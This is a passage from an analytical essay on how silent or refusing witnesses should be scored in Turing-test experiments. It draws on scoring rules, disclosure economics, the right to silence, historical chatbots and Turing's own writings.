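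But Turing also wrote that A tries to cause "the wrong identification", and he asked how often the judge would "decide wrongly". In his game, the number of wrong verdicts always equals the number that are not right, because the judge has only two options. If the judge can also answer "unsure", the two counts can differ. We can't tell from Turing's wording how to score "unsure", because his game didn't allow that verdict.

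Warwick and Shah mention a reading by the philosopher Saul Traiger that is more generous to the machine, in which the judge must identify both witnesses correctly to be right. A machine would then score even if the judge correctly identified it as a machine, provided the judge was unsure about the human. Warwick and Shah leave such games out and count only the verdict on the machine.

Turing's 1952 wording is harder for them to accommodate. In the BBC discussion, he said that a considerable proportion of the jury must be "taken in by the pretence", and a juror who is unsure has not been taken in. This was a two-party test, and Turing may have had a different standard in mind for it, but the discussion is the only place where he says what a machine must do to "pass".

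Turing also said that each jury should judge many times and sometimes meet a real man, so that its members could not say "It must be a machine" every time without proper consideration. A juror who always says "machine" would then sometimes be wrong. This would not deter a juror who always says "unsure", because that verdict is never wrong.

### The 30 per cent pass mark

Warwick and Shah write that Turing set the pass mark at three points in every ten. The figure comes from his prediction about a 70 per cent chance, which he introduced as one of his "own beliefs in the matter". A few lines later he defended publishing conjectures, provided the author makes clear that they are conjectures. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates this prediction from the test itself, as do Wellyanto and colleagues. Temtsin and colleagues say that the prediction was mistaken for a criterion at the 2014 Royal Society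 event.

The 1952 discussion supports them. Newman remarked that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years". In 1950 he had expected machines to reach the 70 per cent figure in about fifty years. Copeland, in his introduction to the discussion, suggests that the later prediction concerns a more substantial success, though Turing might instead have become more pessimistic. If Copeland is right, Turing did not think that a machine that reached the 70 per cent figure would have passed the test.

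In 1950, Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often with a machine in the game as when a man and a woman play it. Copeland therefore treats the man-and-woman game as part of the scoring procedure. Judges were wrong in 57 per cent of the man-and-woman games that Temtsin and colleagues ran, so a machine would have had to mislead them about that often. Judges were wrong in one of the 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo.

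The benchmark is imprecise because it comes from 37 games. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy ran from 28 to 59 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Temtsin and colleagues concede that their statistics alone do not justify preferring the man-and-woman benchmark to chance or to the 70 per cent figure, but they recommend it because it is closer to what Turing wrote.

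The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the percentage an adjustable parameter, so organisers may still choose 30 per cent as the pass mark if they don't attribute the choice to Turing. A silent machine could still pass at 50 or 57 per cent if most judges were undecided and undecided verdicts counted in its favour.

### Thirty invented judges

Suppose 30 judges each meet a silent machine and a talkative human. Eighteen are unsure about the machine, nine call it a machine and three call it human. These numbers are invented, because we can't get real ones from the few silent games played in 2008 and 2014. The table scores these 30 games under five rules, with a pass mark of 30 per cent.

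| Rule | Games counted | Points for the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" counts as a miss | 30 | 21 (70%) | pass |
| Forced choice, and the unsure judges infer the answer from the human | 30 | 3 (10%) | fail |
| Forced choice, and the unsure judges toss a coin | 30 | about 12 (40%) | pass |
| Organisers void the undecided games | 12 | 3 (25%) | fail |
| Silence forfeits the game | 30 | 0 | fail |

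The first rule is Warwick and Shah's. The machine passes comfortably, although only three judges in 30 thought it was human.

A forced choice, in which the judge must name one witness as the machine, is closest to Turing's game. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) argues that some sort of forced choice is necessary, because without one "a gaming of the test would be possible". But it stops the silent machine only if the judges reason from what they know about the other witness, and the rule can't make them do that. The machine already has three points and needs nine, so it passes if six of the 18 unsure judges choose wrongly. If those judges tossed a coin, it would gain about nine points. A two-party test has no other witness, so the score depends entirely on how judges interpret silence.

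The machine only just fails when organisers void the undecided games. If one of the nine judges who said "machine" had said "human" instead, the score would be four in 12, or 33 per cent, and the machine would pass. Voiding undecided games also discards evidence from games with no silence in them. If a judge has talked to two convincing witnesses and can't decide between them, that is evidence that the machine is good at the game.

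A forfeit is the simplest rule to state but the hardest to apply fairly. Organisers would have to exempt breakdowns, or a machine could lose because of a network fault. They would also have to decide what happens when the human is silent. If the human forfeits too, a poor machine could win because a volunteer had stepped away. A forfeit would also override the judges' verdicts, including those of the three who thought the machine was human.

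### The identification ratio

Some researchers score undecided verdicts separately from right and wrong ones. The identification ratio is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of all verdicts, including undecided ones. It is 1 if every judge is right, −1 if every judge is wrong, and 0 at chance level. Sociologists have used it in imitation games between humans, for instance to see whether outsiders can pass as members of a community.

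Segersven and Henttonen used this ratio in their Finnish test. With 17 right verdicts, 16 wrong and three undecided, it was (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03. Before the study, they had registered a rule that the model would pass if the ratio did not differ significantly from zero. It did not (p = 0.865), so ChatGPT 5.2 passed. The model would also have passed under Warwick and Shah's scoring, with 19 points out of 36, or 53 per cent.

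The ratio counts an undecided verdict for neither side, which seems fairer than giving the machine a point. But the pass rule reopens the loophole. If a machine said nothing and left all 36 judges undecided, its ratio would be 0 / 36, which is chance level. A machine that fooled 18 judges and failed to fool the other 18 would get the same score, even though its judges had plenty of evidence and the silent machine's judges had none.

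The silent machine can pass even if some judges decide. In the invented example, the ratio is (9 − 3) / 30, or 0.2. The judges who decided were right three times as often as they were wrong, but a standard t-test, the kind Segersven and Henttonen used, gives a p-value of about 0.08. This isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the machine passes. With more games and the same proportions, it would fail.

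Segersven and Henttonen write that the ratio alone cannot show whether judges did badly because the imitation was skilful or because the judges were not very competent. A machine's silence could also explain a poor result. To tell the first two explanations apart, they examined the judges' reasons for their verdicts, and the same check would quickly show that a machine had been silent.

Their data also allow a simpler remedy. The Finnish judges had to choose one respondent as the human, with no "unsure" option, and rate their confidence from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("completely certain"). The researchers then recoded every verdict rated 1 as undecided. The original choices still exist, so anyone who suspects that the recoding obscures something can score those choices instead.

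Reporting the share of undecided verdicts next to the ratio would also help. In the Finnish study, the judges also gave a verdict after each question, and 24 per cent of those 178 verdicts were undecided, compared with 8 per cent of the final verdicts. A silent machine gives the judge no new information after each question, so its undecided share would probably stay high.

### How current experiments handle it

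Recent experiments mostly avoid the problem by forcing a choice. Temtsin and colleagues gave each judge two sticky notes, marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN", to put on the two laptops. Jones and Bergen collected confidence ratings in their 2025 paper, but these did not affect the score, so a judge who was almost guessing counted as much as one who was certain. Wellyanto and colleagues used a slider that started at 50 and expressed the judge's confidence as the probability that the chosen player was the real target. A judge who leaves the slider at 50 is effectively undecided, but the experimenters still get a verdict.

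Jones and Bergen's pass rule is lenient when there are few games. A machine passes if judges pick it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent. In the invented example with coin-tossing judges, the silent machine wins about 12 games in 30. Thirty games are too few to rule out chance (p is about 0.18), so it would pass. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with between 123 and 254 for each version of a language model, and a win rate of 40 per cent over 254 games would be significantly below half. Their judges could also end a game early by giving a verdict, so they did not have to spend the full five minutes with a silent machine.

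Experimenters also remove games before scoring them. Temtsin and colleagues started with 84 games across their two experiments. They excluded eight because participants had misunderstood their roles, in addition to the two they lost to server trouble. They removed these games because something had gone wrong, not because of the verdict, so Warwick and Shah's complaint about discarding unwelcome results doesn't apply. In the Finnish study, 66 people registered and 36 completed the experiment, and the data included only completed games.

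Researchers who reuse the games can filter them again. For *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to pick out the human in transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments. They kept only dialogues above a minimum length, to ensure enough depth, which left 557 pairs. That filter would probably remove a game in which one witness said almost nothing. The filter is sensible for comparing detectors, but it means the benchmark can't show how a detector would treat a silent witness.

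The closest thing to a penalty for refusing came before any game started. When Temtsin and colleagues were choosing a model, they asked each candidate "Are you a bot?" and "Are you a man or a woman?" They rejected any system that answered yes to the first question or avoided giving a gender to the second. The rule was practical because they needed a machine that would play the part, but many people would also refuse to tell a stranger their gender.

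Wellyanto and colleagues warned their human players that anyone who tried to subvert the game would forfeit that round's prize money. Their example was a player who asked personal questions unrelated to the set topic, and they did not mention silence. A five-dollar prize gives a person a reason to cooperate, but it gives a program none, so a program's forfeit would have to come out of its score.

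### Counting sensible replies

All the rules so far score the machine by the judges' mistakes, so the machine can gain from anything that makes judges do badly. Shieber's 2007 paper offers a way to score what the machine does. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a procedure from theoretical computer science in which a "prover" convinces a "verifier" that a claim is true by answering a series of unpredictable challenges.

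In his example, the prover claims that two large networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles it so that only the structure remains, and asks the prover which one it was. A capable prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and will then be wrong half the time. A false claim has a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of surviving *k* rounds, which is less than one in a thousand after ten.

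The verifier accepts a round only if the reply matches the secret choice. Shieber does not discuss silence. But a blank reply matches neither network, so a prover who sends nothing should fail at once, and the verifier does not have to show that the prover is ignorant.

In a Turing test, the claim is that the witness can respond sensibly to whatever a judge types. People don't always manage this, so Shieber allows some failures. He suggests, for the sake of argument, running *k* tests and requiring sensible responses in at least 75 per cent of them. A witness that passed would be accepted as able to respond sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning. If the tests are a random sample, the probability of wrongly accepting a witness that can't do this is less than e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 15 per cent for 30. A test as small as the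 invented one would therefore not prove much, even about a talkative machine.

The silent machine scores zero out of 30. It does worse than a machine that types at random, Shieber's example of something unintelligent that could pass by luck, because random typing has a tiny chance of producing a good conversation and silence has none.

A refusal does not always lower a witness's score under this method. Shieber calls a response "sensible" if it meets whatever standard of human likeness the judge is checking. He notes that even nonsense can qualify if the judge has asked for it. By the same reasoning, a judge could accept "Count me out on this one" as a sensible response to a request for a sonnet, or accept a blank after asking someone's age for the fifth time. A witness that occasionally declines but otherwise talks well can still reach 75 per cent.

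The drawback is that this is not quite Turing's game, because the judge assesses replies instead of working out which witness is which. Shieber regards much of Turing's set-up as "incidental to the underlying goal", whereas Warwick and Shah believe that organisers should "stick to what Turing said about the game". That is a reasonable objection to Shieber, but it also counts against their own "unsure" box.

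### Who has to prove what

These scoring rules differ in who has the burden of proof. In an oral examination, the candidate has it, so a candidate who says nothing fails, even though the examiner has not shown that they are ignorant. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has it, so a defendant who says nothing may still go free. Turing used both comparisons, but he used the law court only to explain what a jury could say to the machine.

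Warwick and Shah treat the machine as a defendant. They criticize the test for requiring a machine to "condemn itself by its utterances", and they complain that judges catch machines by their mistakes and give them little credit for what they do right. If the judge has to prove the case against the machine, as a prosecutor does, an undecided verdict counts as an acquittal.

Failing to expose a machine doesn't prove that it thinks, just as failing to convict a defendant doesn't prove that he is innocent. The argument that a machine can pass by staying silent depends on shifting the burden of proof. At first the judge has to prove that the witness is a machine. When the judge can't, the machine gets the credit an examiner would give a candidate who had answered well.

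Putting the burden on the witness has a drawback, because it falls on the human witnesses too. Copeland reports that at the Loebner contest in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. He thinks they were determined not to be fooled. An awkward or quiet person would do badly with judges like these. That would be a serious injustice in a trial, where the verdict has consequences for the person, but a volunteer in a Turing test faces no such consequences. The test examines the claim that the machine can hold its own in conversation, so it is reasonable to ask the people who make that claim to let it talk.

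## What a refusal tells the judge

A refusal is evidence that the witness is a machine if machines refuse more often than humans, and that the witness is human if they refuse less often. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability that a machine would refuse divided by the probability that a human would.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge starts with even odds, and 10 per cent of machines and 2 per cent of humans send nothing during a game. These rates are invented, and they give a likelihood ratio of 5. Among 100 machines and 100 humans, ten machines and two humans would be silent, so a silent witness is about 83 per cent likely to be a machine.

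Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the judge asks an intrusive question and 50 per cent of machines and 40 per cent of humans say they won't answer it. Out of 100 machines and 100 humans, 90 witnesses would refuse and 50 of those would be machines, so a spoken refusal makes it only about 56 per cent likely that the witness is a machine. Refusal is weaker evidence than silence, even though machines refuse this question five times as often as they go silent, because so many humans refuse too.

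Breakdowns make silence weaker evidence that a witness is a machine. If a network fault also cuts off 5 per cent of all witnesses, human or machine, about 14.5 per cent of machines and 6.9 per cent of humans are silent, and the chance that a silent witness is a machine falls from 83 per cent to about 68. The judges who wondered about computer trouble in the 2008 and 2014 games therefore had good reason to be less confident. But 68 per cent is still well above even odds, so on these numbers a judge who had to choose should say "machine". Typed refusals such as "I'd rather not say" don't have this problem, because a network fault can't produce them.

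The likelihood ratios of several blanks can be multiplied only if the blanks have independent causes. Three independent blanks, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would have a combined ratio of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, which would make "machine" more than 99 per cent likely. But a broken connection or a fit of sulking would produce all three blanks, so the second and third add little to the first.

In a three-party test, the judge also knows that the other witness is talking. With the first set of rates and no faults, this only slightly raises the probability that the silent witness is the machine, from 83 to 84 per cent. If the judge puts the intrusive question to both witnesses and only one refuses, the 56 per cent rises to 60. The judge will usually learn much more from what the other witness says than from the fact that it answered.

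Jones and Bergen's 2023 report on a public online test, *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?*, noted that a machine could reach a 50 per cent success rate by giving the judge "no information whatsoever". A silent machine could do this only if humans go silent as often as machines do, or if judges don't know that the rates differ. Researchers do not seem to have measured these rates. Jones and Bergen's 2024 test excluded seven participants who ended the game before the witness sent a message, so its results leave out the people who gave up on a blank screen.

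### When witnesses can choose

So far the refusal rates have been fixed, but a witness that knows how judges interpret refusals may change its behaviour. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed a similar problem, in which sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

Suppose five sellers have goods of quality 1 to 5. Each can prove the quality at no cost, and a buyer pays any silent seller the average quality of all the silent ones. If nobody speaks, the price is 3, so the sellers with qualities 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs. The average among the remaining three is then 2, so the seller with quality 3 speaks too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the seller with quality 2 also speaks. Only the seller with quality 1 has no reason to speak, so a buyer should assume that a silent seller's goods are of the lowest quality. Economists call this process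 unravelling.

In a Turing test, the corresponding quality is how human a witness can seem. Witnesses that converse well gain by talking, so the silent ones are those whose words would expose them. A judge who reasons this way should conclude that a silent witness is a machine, and probably one that imitates people poorly.

The result depends on conditions that a Turing test only partly meets. The sellers can prove their claims, but a witness can't prove over a text link that it grew up in Leeds, though it can show that it can hold a conversation by holding one. Unravelling therefore applies better to a witness that says nothing all game than to one that declines to give a particular fact. Speaking must also have no downside, but a person who dislikes discussing their weight finds it unpleasant to answer. Finally, the buyer must know that the seller could have spoken, and a judge looking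 at a blank line doesn't know whether the witness could have.

People don't always draw the sceptical conclusion even when the conditions hold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU column about voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

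An "unsure" verdict on a silent witness looks like the same misplaced trust, though the judges in the real silent games could reasonably suspect a fault. Judges also get little practice. In Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, each participant judged four games and learned the witnesses' identities after each one. In their 2023 test, they found no sign that judges became more accurate with more games, but 91 per cent of participants played fewer than four. Silence is probably too rare for judges to learn much about it in so few games.

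### Whether silence can help honest witnesses

Unravelling suggests that silence should count heavily against a witness. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The right to silence helps the innocent*, argued that courts can better identify innocent people if they don't treat silence this way. They were answering the common view that the right to silence impedes the search for truth and helps only criminals.

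If a court may hold silence against a suspect, a guilty suspect has a reason to invent an innocent story. Innocent suspects tell similar stories, and some have no evidence to support them. Jurors know that some of these stories are invented, so they discount every story without evidence, including the true ones, and convict some innocent people. If the court may not hold silence against a suspect, a guilty one may stay silent rather than tell a lie that could be exposed. Jurors then hear fewer false stories and can give more credit to the rest.

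In an invented example, 100 innocent and 100 guilty suspects all tell uncorroborated stories, and half the stories are true. If 60 of the guilty stay silent instead, 100 of the remaining 140 stories are true, or about 71 per cent.

Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, developed the idea into a formal model in which suspects know whether they are guilty but not what witnesses have told the police. He found that a right to silence can reduce wrongful convictions of innocent suspects who tell the truth. It may also reduce the overall conviction rate without changing the confession rate. He reported that the best available data fit his model but not its competitors. The argument has had many critics, however, and it assumes that suspects weigh their options rationally.

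In a Turing test, the honest human corresponds to the innocent suspect and the machine to the guilty one. If machines chose silence over invented life stories, judges could have more trust in witnesses who did describe their lives. But machines probably would not choose silence. The law can restrict what a jury infers from silence, whereas a Turing test judge may infer anything, so a silent machine risks being identified as one. Organisers could remove that risk by recording every silent game as "unsure", the option that Warwick and Shah kept for the worst case. Weak machines would then have a reason to go silent, and the people playing against them would be easier to recognise as human.

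A capable machine would still have little reason to stop imitating people, because lying is easy and carries little risk. A guilty suspect has to worry that a witness will contradict his alibi, but in a five-minute chat nobody can check where a machine says it grew up. Jones and Bergen even gave their models a name, a city and a list of languages at the start of each game.

The argument also doesn't help honest people who would rather not answer. In Seidmann and Stein's account, the right to silence makes innocent suspects more believable when they talk. The human witness who would not tell a judge where they grew up stayed silent on that question, and would be grouped with any machines that refused. A ban on holding silence against the accused would protect this person directly in court, but in a Turing test they depend on the judge's good sense.

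### Refusing every time

A witness can make its refusals less revealing by refusing every question of a given kind, whether or not the true answer would be damaging. This is a uniform refusal policy. Suppose that one in five employees at a firm is ill. If employees refuse to discuss their health only when they are ill, a refusal reveals the illness, but if they all refuse every time, a refusal leaves the chance of illness at one in five. Similarly, a machine could refuse all questions about its surroundings so that the judge can't tell which ones it was unable to answer.

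The policy hides the answer, but following it may still reveal what sort of witness is refusing. To take another invented example, if 30 per cent of machines and 3 per cent of humans refused every personal question, a witness that did so would have about a 91 per cent chance of being a machine. Refusals give the judge evidence about the witness's nature unless humans and machines follow the policy equally often.

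Organisers can bring this about by giving all witnesses the same instruction. Warwick and Shah write in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that they asked the human witnesses in their 2012 and 2014 tests not to reveal their specific identity or personal information. Some of these witnesses may therefore have refused to answer questions because they were following instructions. If the machines had followed the same rule and the judges had known about it, a refusal to give a surname would not have helped the judges tell humans from machines.

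A judge can't tell from one refusal whether the policy is uniform. At the Royal Society in 2014, the program Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, refused to give its weight, saying its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information about itself. But it had just given its height, and it went on to give its gender and age before refusing to state its qualifications. It plainly didn't apply the rule uniformly, so a suspicious judge might have wondered whether it simply had no stored answer about its weight. The judge in this test marked both the program and the human "unsure".

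Uniform policies are also hard to keep up because of unravelling. Witnesses with a harmless answer are tempted to give it, and each time one does, the remaining refusals look more suspicious.

### Guarded witnesses in real tests

ELIZA is the best-known case of a guarded machine doing well. In the 2023 test by Jones and Bergen, judges took it for a human in 27 per cent of 60 games. The best version of GPT-3.5 reached 14 per cent, and several versions of GPT-4 also did worse than ELIZA.

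ELIZA builds its replies from templates and pieces of the user's own messages, so it evades questions but neither refuses them outright nor goes silent. Jones and Bergen suggested several reasons for its success. Its cautious replies make it seem uncooperative, but they don't expose it through false facts or obscure knowledge. It also lacks the helpful, friendly and wordy style that people expect from a modern chatbot. Some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI, and so was more likely a person being difficult on purpose.

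This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading transcripts and judges' comments. The researchers did not test it by varying how guarded the program was. Being guarded helped ELIZA beat some language models that were playing badly, but judges still recognised it as a machine in 73 per cent of its games.

Judges interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the 2025 test by Jones and Bergen, one judge chose ELIZA as the human and explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Another chose ELIZA over a real person and commented, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", apparently referring to the person. In the 2024 test, a judge correctly identified ELIZA partly because it made no effort to seem human.

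In 2025, some of the most accurate verdicts came with comments about how a witness handled questions, such as "Witness B always asks question back", or comments that a witness had not known something an AI should know. Evasion and ignorance can look similar to a judge who wanted an answer, but saying "no idea" now makes a witness seem more human, because people expect a machine to know.

How much an evasive answer tells the judge depends on which humans the judge compares the machine with. PARRY benefited because its judges compared it with patients who had paranoia. *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (Rapp, 1990), posted to an online discussion group, includes an exchange in which the program was asked how it would pay for rent and food outside the hospital. It replied, "It's about eight o'clock." In another conversation it said, "You harp on the same questions too much."

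If a program like this evades 60 per cent of questions and ordinary volunteers evade 10 per cent, an evasion makes it about 86 per cent likely that the judge is talking to the machine. If the program is compared instead with real patients who evade 55 per cent, that probability drops to 52 per cent. All three rates are invented, but the drop illustrates why the persona was so useful. Rapp describes a test in which ten psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real patient by terminal, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Five identified the program correctly, which is the average result of guessing, though with ten judges the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

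Real people do not always get the same allowance. The table lists some witnesses who declined to answer or gave very little away, though all of them replied in words.

| Witness | What the witness did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman (machine) | refused to give its weight and qualifications | unsure |
| Eugene Goostman (machine) | refused to say what it had for breakfast | human |
| Human, 2012 | claimed to have no name and to recall neither school nor work | machine |
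| Human, in a test by Warwick and Shah | said they were bored with a question about an Italian word | machine |
| Human, in the 2024 test by Jones and Bergen | would not say where they grew up | machine |

We can't tell from these cases how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers chose them as illustrations, but they suggest the manner of a refusal matters. When asked the breakfast question, which Braithwaite had asked Turing about in 1952, Eugene called it "provocative", asked whether this was "the third degree", and soon drew the judge into an argument. Warwick and Shah think taking control of the conversation helped the program. The human with no name gave short, flat replies, and Warwick and Shah considered the judge's mistake defensible because those replies "gave nothing away". That witness may only have been following the instruction to keep their identity private.

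Warwick and Shah blame the judge's mistake in the fourth case on a misunderstanding, so boredom may not have caused it. The witness had taken the word "familiar" in a sexual sense that the judge didn't seem to know. Cooperative people can also fail to convince judges that they are human. Warwick himself chatted willingly as a witness in 2012, and none of his six judges marked him as human.

### "As an AI language model"

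Some spoken refusals directly reveal that the speaker is a machine. For *The Turing Deception*, Noever and Ciolino (2022) put questions from Turing's 1950 paper to ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. Asked about the length of its hair, ChatGPT replied that it was an AI language model with no physical attributes. Given Turing's chess problem, it said it could not play chess, and it declined to give a view of Picasso, saying it had no personal opinions. It answered the addition problem and, unlike Turing's witness, got the sum right.

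A judge in a Turing test could easily have identified ChatGPT as a machine from the reason it gave in these replies, though this was not such a test, since nobody was trying to guess what it was. Turing's witness also gave a reason when it declined to write a sonnet, but a human could have given the same one. A blank reply would have concealed the machine better than the stock phrase did, because a blank has many possible causes.

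Even the stock phrase doesn't prove that a witness is a machine. Some human witnesses in the 2023 test pretended to be an AI for fun, and Jones and Bergen report that some judges cited this as a reason for deciding that a witness was human. Designers were also suppressing the phrase by then, in that test by telling the models in the prompt never to say anything that suggested they were not human. Judges still sometimes identified a machine by its avoidance of taboo subjects. Swearing when asked would have removed that clue, but a polite person might also have refused to swear.

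### The cues that a refusal removes

A refusal also deprives the judge of the cues in a written answer. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) studied these cues with more than 3,800 human participants. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. Judges then saw one human and one machine answer about the same story and had to say which was which.

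Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge might fail to identify a text's source. Either the text doesn't contain the necessary information (a failure of encoding), or it does but the judge doesn't extract it (a failure of readout). A statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could separate human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 93 per cent. Human judges did better than chance against both models but found GPT-5 much harder. Since most of the information was still in GPT-5's text, their difficulty was largely one of readout.

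A blank line is an extreme failure of encoding, because it gives the judge no length, typing errors or punctuation to examine, only the fact that the witness sent nothing. A short written refusal gives the judge little more. Length was the most informative cue in GPT-4's answers, which were longer than human ones, and a witness that writes "rather not say" hides that difference.

ELIZA's evasions seem to have contained clues that some human judges missed. When Hager and colleagues gave the transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments to AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time, although they may have been helped by seeing its well-known style in their training data. The same two models were right in fewer than 60 per cent of cases when the witness was a language model with a persona.

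The Finnish test suggests which cues a judge would be worst off without. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge had used. Judges who relied on language, such as slang or grammar, were wrong more often than right, with an identification ratio of −0.35. Colloquial Finnish misled them most often. Judges did somewhat better, at 0.14, when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes. They did best, at 0.29, when they used what they knew about language models' abilities and habits, though that figure comes from only 24 verdicts.

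Segersven and Henttonen did not study refusals, but their results suggest that a casually worded refusal could be especially unhelpful to a judge. If a witness answers a question about its childhood with "nah, not telling you", the judge gets slang, which tends to mislead, instead of memories that might have helped. A blank line also withholds the memories, but it doesn't add misleading slang.

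## Whether declining to answer shows intelligence

A judge who correctly identifies a silent witness as a machine still doesn't know whether it is intelligent. Warwick and Shah seem to give two answers. Early in the paper they suggest that the truly intelligent machine is "the one that knows when and why to be silent", and ask why it should ingratiate itself with humanlike replies. In their conclusion they write that passing the test by staying silent can't be "any indication at all of a thinking entity", because otherwise stones would think too.

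The two claims are compatible because one concerns a machine that chooses which questions to leave unanswered, and the other concerns a machine that answers none. A single blank reply looks the same from either machine, so any evidence of intelligence has to come from the pattern of a witness's answers and refusals.

### Three machines that decline

Suppose a judge asks a witness 20 questions. Ten are ordinary questions about films, lunch or the weather. A sensible person might well leave the other ten unanswered, because five are rude and five ask for something the witness couldn't know, such as "What number am I thinking of?" Judges in real tests can type stranger things, as the philosopher Ned Block did at the 2005 Loebner Prize when he entered strings of letters that weren't words.

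| Machine | Ordinary questions declined | Rude or unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| always silent | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| silent at random, half the time | about 5 of 10 | about 5 of 10 |
| selective | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The always-silent machine and the selective machine are both certain to decline a rude question, and the random machine has an even chance of declining. One such silence therefore can't distinguish the selective machine from the always-silent one, and it favours the selective machine over the random one by only two to one. The next ordinary question is more useful, because the selective machine will answer it and the always-silent one won't. Over all 20 questions, the random machine has a 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> chance, or about one in a million, of matching the selective machine's pattern.

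The selective machine's refusals, like its ten answers, are evidence of intelligence, because they indicate that it can tell which questions it is in no position to answer. Suppose a fourth machine answers the ordinary questions equally well but also answers the ten awkward ones. It says 37 when asked what number the judge is thinking of. The two machines differ only on the awkward questions, and the selective one handles the unanswerable ones better.

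How much a refusal shows about a machine's intelligence depends on how the machine produces it. A programmer could make a program go quiet whenever a question contained the phrase "how old". The judge can detect this by asking how old the Forth Bridge is, which such a program would also refuse to answer. The judge can also give a reason for asking the witness's age, such as that the right dose of a medicine depends on it. A witness that had declined only because the question was rude should then answer. The examiner in Turing's imaginary viva used a similar method when he suggested changes to the sonnet.

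Follow-up questions like these help the judge work out the "why" in Warwick and Shah's phrase. A series of blanks can show when a witness declines to answer, but not why. A witness who refuses in words can give a reason, which the judge can then test.

The judge also has to decide which questions deserve an answer, and people disagree about this. Many intelligent people will tell a stranger their age, so answering a rude question is little evidence of stupidity. Unanswerable questions are a better test because nobody can know the answers.

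### Intelligent machines that fail

Warwick and Shah's remark about ingratiating replies suggests a machine that could converse but sees no reason to. It would probably lose the game, but Turing would not have concluded that it couldn't think. He considered the objection that the game is weighted against machines. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can still play the game satisfactorily.

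On this view, success in the game is enough to credit a machine with thinking, but a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

If passing the test is evidence of intelligence, failing it must be evidence against intelligence, even if only slight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 per cent of intelligent machines would pass and 0.1 per cent of unintelligent ones would. If the odds start even, a pass raises the probability that the machine is intelligent from 50 per cent to 99, whereas a failure lowers it only to 47. An intelligent machine that refuses to take part therefore only slightly weakens the case for its intelligence. But it also gives the judge no reason to call it intelligent, and its makers would have to demonstrate its intelligence some other way.

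### Why an infallible machine must sometimes be silent

Turing had already written about machines that give no answer. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947, included in Copeland's *The Essential Turing*), he considered a machine meant to sort the formulae of a logical system into provable and unprovable.

A logical system has starting formulae and rules for deriving others from them. A formula is provable if the rules lead to it in a finite number of steps. A machine that works through all the possible derivations one by one will eventually reach any provable formula. If a formula is unprovable, the search never ends, and the machine can't distinguish this case from one where the proof is very long. In the 1930s Turing and other logicians proved that for some systems no other method avoids this problem. A machine whose answers about such formulae are always correct "must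 in some cases fail to give an answer".

The reason is easier to see with the kind of question Turing used in 1950, which asks whether some machine will ever answer "Yes". Suppose a machine called the contrarian works out how the witness will reply to the question "Will the contrarian ever answer 'Yes'?" and then does the opposite. If the witness replies "Yes", the contrarian never answers "Yes". If the witness replies "No", the contrarian answers "Yes". Both replies are wrong, so a witness that never makes mistakes can't give either. The contrarian then waits for ever for a reply and never answers "Yes". The true answer is therefore "No", but it would have been false if the witness had given it.

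Critics could use this result to argue that machines are inferior to mathematicians. They could say that a mathematician who got stuck would look for new methods of proof, and so ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula. Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". It could give occasional wrong answers instead of sometimes giving none. For example, its designer could make it stop searching after a week and answer "unprovable".

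Turing pointed out that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. People easily overlook those blunders, but would probably allow the machine "no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He returned to the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951 that *Philosophia Mathematica* printed in 1996. There he called the danger of mistakes an "unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to find an entirely new method, and said that the most reliable people don't usually find one.

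If Turing was right, a machine that avoided every mistake would also give up the attempts that lead to new methods, which counts against the idea that a machine is wiser the more often it declines. But his silent machine is a poor example of knowing when to be silent, because it is still searching and hasn't decided to withhold anything.

The machine could also reply "I don't know" when the week is up, an option Turing didn't mention in the lecture. It would always reply and never be wrong, but it would leave some formulae undecided. This is abstention, or declining to answer because one is not confident. Researchers now measure how well language models do it.

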